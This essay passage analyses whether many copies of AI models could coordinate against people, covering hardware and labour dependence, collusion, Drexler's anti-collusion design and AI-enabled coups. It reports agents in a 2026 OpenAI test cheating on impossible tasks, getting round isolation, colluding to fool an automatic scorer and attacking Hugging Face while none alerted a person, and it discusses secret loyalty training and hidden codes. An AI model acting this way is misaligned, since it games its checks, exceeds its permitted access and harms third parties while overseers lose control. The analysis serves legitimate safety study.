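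AIs also depend on people for replacement hardware. Suppose AI chips last five years on average. An AI population running on 20 million of them would need 4 million new ones a year to stay the same size. If chip production stopped, most of the AIs would be gone within about five years unless somebody found a way to run more of them on each chip. A human population with no births would take about a century to disappear.

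Karnofsky compares AIs with people on another planet to show that AIs could be dangerous without bodies. He says we would worry if a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people elsewhere in space were trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. That seems right, but the comparison leaves out AIs' dependence on infrastructure that we could turn off. The people in space would have their own farms and power stations beyond our reach, whereas AIs rely on data centres and power stations in places like Indiana and Tennessee.

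Owning the hardware gives people a strong advantage as long as they are willing to use it. Karnofsky expects companies to use AIs throughout the economy, perhaps including to control robots and weapons, because it will be profitable. The more that hospitals, banks and armies rely on AIs, the more disruptive it would be to switch them off, and the harder it would be for people to agree that the danger was serious enough to justify it. Owning the hardware would also help less if large numbers of AIs were running outside their owners' control.

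### Work that needs hands

An AI that can do anything a person can do from a computer still can't mine copper, lay cable or replace a failed transformer. A billion such AIs couldn't do this work either, and their chips depend on it.

Robots could fill this gap, but there are few of them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, roughly one for every thousand people of working age. The number had grown 9 per cent in a year, and at that rate it would take about 80 years to reach five billion, or about one per person of working age. Most of these robots repeat a few fixed movements, such as welding the same seam on each car, and could not repair a power station. If robots became useful for general work, companies would build them much faster, but they would need mines, factories and vehicles, which are harder to copy than software.

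Karnofsky replies that AIs could work through people who took their side and through machines they operated remotely. This would require persuading or paying many people, much as Cortés depended on his allies. Even armies need many people behind the front. According to MacKay, in the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 the Allies had about eight support troops for every ten who fought, and the Germans had about five. An AI side would need a far larger share of its support to come from people, at least until it had enough robots.

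The need for physical industry is a stronger objection to the idea that AIs could win and then carry on without people than to the idea that they could do great harm, because breaking things generally takes less industry than making them. AIs would have a reason not to break what they run on only if they cared about their own survival.

### Does intelligence or number bring power?

Grace argues that intelligence has been a poor guide to who rules. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but have no power over them. She cites a rough estimate that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and notes that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Insects are equally good evidence that numbers are a poor guide too, since they outnumber people many millions of times over and don't rule anyone.

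One reply is that people are all so similar in ability that comparing them reveals little about very different minds. Grace answers that computers reached amateur level at chess in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, which suggests that the range of human ability is wide. This answer is reasonable for chess, but it doesn't bear on the argument from copying, which compares one society's total labour with another's and doesn't assume that any AI is cleverer than a person.

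Her comparison with corporations is closer to that argument. Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual and don't always want what is good for people. If those features were enough for a takeover, corporations should have taken over already. But a corporation is made of people who can quit, refuse or report a crime, and it can't add ten thousand trained staff overnight. Also, one corporation did take power on a large scale. The East India Company ruled much of India by the early nineteenth century, with an army of mostly Indian soldiers.

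Barak and Edelman object that people will have AIs on their side, so the contest to consider is between people helped by AIs and AIs acting for themselves. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AIs. They expect the AI engineers to be valuable in both firms but the AI chief executive to add little, because long-range plans depend on what many other people will do. Beyond a certain point in the future, nobody can predict that much better than a simple rule of thumb, just as extra computing barely improves a weather forecast for next month.

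Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the army entrance tests of Swedish men. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, but the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if quick reasoning were the key to running a large organisation, boards would recruit from the top thousandth of scorers. But whom boards hire is weak evidence about how much better a far superior planner would do. The essay is also from 2022, when reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games. Companies now routinely use it to train language models, and AI agents work through software jobs in many steps, so AIs may be able to plan usefully further ahead than it seemed then.

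The point about sides holds up better, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let H be the number of human workers and A the number of human-equivalent AIs, and suppose a fraction f of the AIs turn against people while the rest keep working for them. The hostile AIs outnumber everyone else only if f × A is greater than H + (1 − f) × A, which means

f > 1/2 + H / (2 × A)

With five billion human workers and five billion AIs or fewer, AIs that turned against humans could not outnumber the humans and the remaining AIs combined. With 10 billion AIs, more than three-quarters would have to turn, and with 50 billion, more than 55 per cent. Staying below these fractions does not guarantee safety, because a side can win without the larger number, as the conquests and Fain's battles show. But a takeover that relies on numbers, as Karnofsky's does, needs more than half of all AIs to act together, whichever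 companies made them.

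## Would the copies act together, and for whom?

People who would all gain from a revolt often fail to start one, because whoever moves first takes most of the risk. Shulman argued in 2010 that copies of one emulated human brain could overcome this problem more easily. He called a group of copies a superorganism if each member was ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

Shulman thought a copy might accept deletion because it didn't regard deletion as death. If a copy saved last night can replace the one running today, the loss is like waking up with no memory of an evening out. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. A copy might also regard deletion as death and accept it for a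 cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies of her would carry on her life's projects.

In his most alarming example, two powers are at war, and whichever strikes first destroys the other but loses 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Hardly any ordinary population would accept that loss, but a superorganism might, because it could soon run replacements for its lost members on new hardware.

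Copies would become less alike over time because different experiences would change their values. Shulman proposes thoroughly testing a saved copy and repeatedly replacing the working copies with fresh duplicates of it. Language models already work somewhat like this, since every new instance starts from the same weights.

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted that shared values would achieve so much. Evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small teams, but much less in nations. Even minds with identical values can coordinate badly, just as two drivers who both want to avoid a crash may swerve into each other. Hanson also objected that restarting every copy from one saved state would erase what the copies had learned in different jobs. He thought contracts and property rights could provide most of the coordination instead. For example, a copy could agree,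 before it started running, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He accepted that workers copied from one trained original would coordinate a bit better than others, but saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

### Same weights, different instructions

If a landlord and a tenant each ask an instance of the same model to negotiate the rent, one instance will argue for a higher rent and the other for a lower one, even though their weights are identical. Instances also act on what they have read, so one that has seen a supplier's forged invoices will give different advice about that supplier from one that has not. The owner decides which tools an instance can use, whether it can contact other instances, and when it stops.

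Identical weights make instances likely to respond alike to the same situation, and this matters most for rare failures. Suppose each of a million instances has a 1 per cent chance of turning against its owner. If the chances are independent, about 10,000 instances will turn, and almost never more than 10,500. If instead there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in the weights makes all of them turn, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will. The expected number is the same in both cases, but only the shared flaw could realistically cause a majority to turn.

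Even a shared flaw might have no effect until the instances encountered the situation that triggered it. An instance translating a contract might never encounter that situation unless another instance described it.

### Drexler's argument

Karnofsky assumes that AIs will coordinate against people. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks such assumptions have led researchers to neglect a promising route to safety. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) adapts an argument from his earlier report about what makes collusion easy or hard. Collusion is easier when the participants are few and alike, can talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do, and when the plan can succeed without everyone taking part.

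Developers can create the opposite conditions, and Drexler thinks they would often have ordinary reasons to do so. Several competing models can propose answers to a question while others look for faults in those answers. Each system can receive only the information its task requires, and few need to exchange messages. If the models also start each task with no memory of the last, they cannot reward each other for past favours. People would make the important choices, with advice from competing AIs.

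Suppose ten AI auditors check a plan, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting a plot. The chance that none of them reports it is about 11 per cent if they decide independently, but 80 per cent if they are copies that always decide alike. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on the auditors being different, or at least having different information and aims.

He claims that developers can prevent collusion, not that it will never happen. A case of AIs colluding would therefore refute him only if the developers had set up the conditions he recommends. His argument also gives little reason to think that systems without those conditions won't collude.

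The main reply is that very capable AIs would understand the arrangement and find a way around it. If twenty of them would each do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, they might cooperate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would decide. People could not predict the AIs well enough to join the pact. The AIs could cooperate even with different goals, as long as the deal left each of them better off.

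An AI caught deceiving people would probably face shutdown, though, which gives each AI a reason to inform on the others before one of them informs on it. A coalition of AIs with different goals might also break up once one member was strong enough to overpower the rest, and some members might prefer a deal with people. The reply is strongest for AIs far more capable than people, whereas the argument from copying assumes only human-level ability. But at any level of ability, a copy of a model can guess what another copy will do by considering what it would do itself.

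Drexler's point about numbers fits secret plots better than open revolts. A secret plot becomes riskier as it grows because any member can expose it, but an open revolt becomes safer. Authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large one could find enough supporters for a coup.

### What 1,200 agents did

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had ordered the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, and they describe how the attack came about in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three researchers work for METR and one for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

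OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which requires each agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Its designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found a place to leave messages for others. They came to believe that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they worked together on ways to fool it, which led to the attack.

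| What the investigators counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents OpenAI launched | tens of thousands |
| Agents that used the message board, 8–13 July | about 1,200 |
| Messages and files they posted | over 70,000 |
| Agents active on the board as the attack spread | 533 |
| Share of those 533 that quickly joined | over 90% |
| Agents that joined in total | about 700 |
| Agents found to have considered alerting a person | 3 to 6 |
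| Agents that tried to alert a person | 0 |

The 700 are about 58 per cent of the 1,200 agents that used the board, but that probably understates how willing the agents were, because some had finished before the attack began. The figure for the 533 is a better measure, though it does not describe OpenAI's agents in general. If OpenAI launched 20,000, only 6 per cent used the board, and those were mostly agents already looking for a way to cheat. Most of the others probably never saw the board, so they were not choosing to stay away from it.

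The investigators had an AI classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, and 25 had received an assignment from another agent. Most therefore expected the attack to help with their own task, though many had only a vague idea how. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

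Some agents accepted losses for the group. Several ended their own runs early, or risked breaking them, to collect information about the scorer that only the others could use. One that still had a very large budget gave it up after the others urged it to. This resembles the self-sacrifice that Shulman described, but the agents usually had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and many volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway. OpenAI had also trained its agents to work with other agents in some settings, which might explain part of the behaviour.

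The agents also had to work at cooperating. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The agents invented rules for pausing and vetoing work, but they still overwrote each other's files, and at least one accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. Although nearly all the attackers ran on the same model, they had no way of knowing which agents to believe. This fits Hanson's view that similar minds can coordinate poorly.

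Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept taking part in other ways. A third asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation. None reported the attack to a person, even though people could have stopped it. A few thought reporting wasn't their job, or saw no easy way to do it.

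These are close to the conditions that Drexler says favour collusion. About 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of one unreleased OpenAI model. They had similar tasks, could read each other's posts for days, and did not need everyone to join. Only their large number made collusion harder. OpenAI had intended to limit communication, as Drexler recommends, but the agents got around this. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

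Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the attack feels to her more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of instances running inside an AI company, and that such a group could recruit newer models and gradually take control of the company. She was also struck that agents did not leave the work to others, even when it didn't help with their own tasks.

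Her worry about hidden groups seems reasonable, since nobody told these agents to organise. But "more than halfway" is hard to justify from the counts. The agents shared the aim of passing a test because OpenAI had given them all the same kind of test. An instance booking flights for a customer would have had no reason to join them. The investigators also relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

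### When the copies obey

Copies that always follow instructions would not revolt, but they could give their owner great power over other people. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because army and KGB units would not storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this kind of protection. They point out in their summary that even dictators depend on others, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. If AIs did that work, a leader would no longer need those people's consent.

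"AI-Enabled Coups" argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. Someone inside a company might also secretly train a model to be loyal to them while it appeared to serve its users. A few officials might keep the best systems for planning, persuasion and weapons design to themselves.

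Shulman had described part of this danger in 2010. He wrote that a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one loyal mind, and replace them often enough that their loyalty never changed. He imagined one copy for each of the other residents. The copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. By comparison, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff in 1989, or one for about every 180 people. At the rate Nvidia reported for DeepSeek's model, one agent for each of East Germany's 16 million people would need about 280,000 GB300 chips, which is about 8 per cent of the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025.

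Those agents could read messages and write reports, but they could not arrest anyone. A leader would still need people to make arrests until there were enough capable robots, so AI would probably let leaders stop relying on officials sooner than on soldiers.

A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* describes another risk for the leader. Someone who seizes power with AIs has to trust them, and cannot easily use people to control them at the same time. If the AIs had aims of their own, the coup would make it much easier for them to take over.

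In a September 2025 interview, Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run one to three of their smartest models in a million copies, there are "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. His numbers give anywhere from one to 15 models. He added that nobody can yet choose the values of those minds, because researchers don't know how to specify them reliably.

Instances of one model can serve both sides of a lawsuit, so "ten minds" is a poor description of the AIs' daily work. It better describes the choices that instructions leave open, where a million copies would probably tend toward the same choice.

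### Rival owners and different models

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share their best systems with several groups, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier. If an army used one company's model to plan operations and another's to check that orders were legal, someone plotting a coup would have to corrupt both.

A mix of models also makes a united revolt less likely, though it makes a small one more likely. Suppose ten equally common models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of turning against people. The chance that at least one turns is about 10 per cent, but the chance that six or more do, enough for a majority, is about one in five billion. With a single model, the chance that all the AIs turn is 1 per cent. Real models would not be independent, since developers use similar methods and much of the same text, and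 models from different companies already share many errors. The true chance that a majority turns therefore lies between one in five billion and 1 per cent.

No company's models are close to a majority now. Even OpenAI had only about 11 per cent of the AI computing power operating at the end of 2025.

The July incident provides only a hint about how different models behave. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10 per cent of the transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the board, but only about 5 per cent of the attackers. Its instances may have been less willing to join or finished sooner. Both models came from OpenAI, so the incident doesn't show whether the agents would have trusted agents from a rival company.

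Different owners could run copies of the same model. Two hostile governments could both use one open model, or one could steal the other's. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies assume Chinese intelligence has probably already got into their systems. If both sides ran copies of one model, the copies would have conflicting instructions but share any flaw in the weights.

Rivalry could also make the AIs less safe. Shulman expected that countries which restricted copying would fall behind those that did not, and might then drop their restrictions. His solution was to have rivals watch each other. Two governments, each run by a different group of copies, would contribute members to joint inspection teams, and each member would have its own way of raising the alarm. Their messages would be public, and short enough to make hidden codes difficult. The inspectors would regularly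 return to a saved state so that they could not take home what they had learned. The scheme is elaborate, and it would fail if the two groups of copies were more loyal to each other than to their governments.
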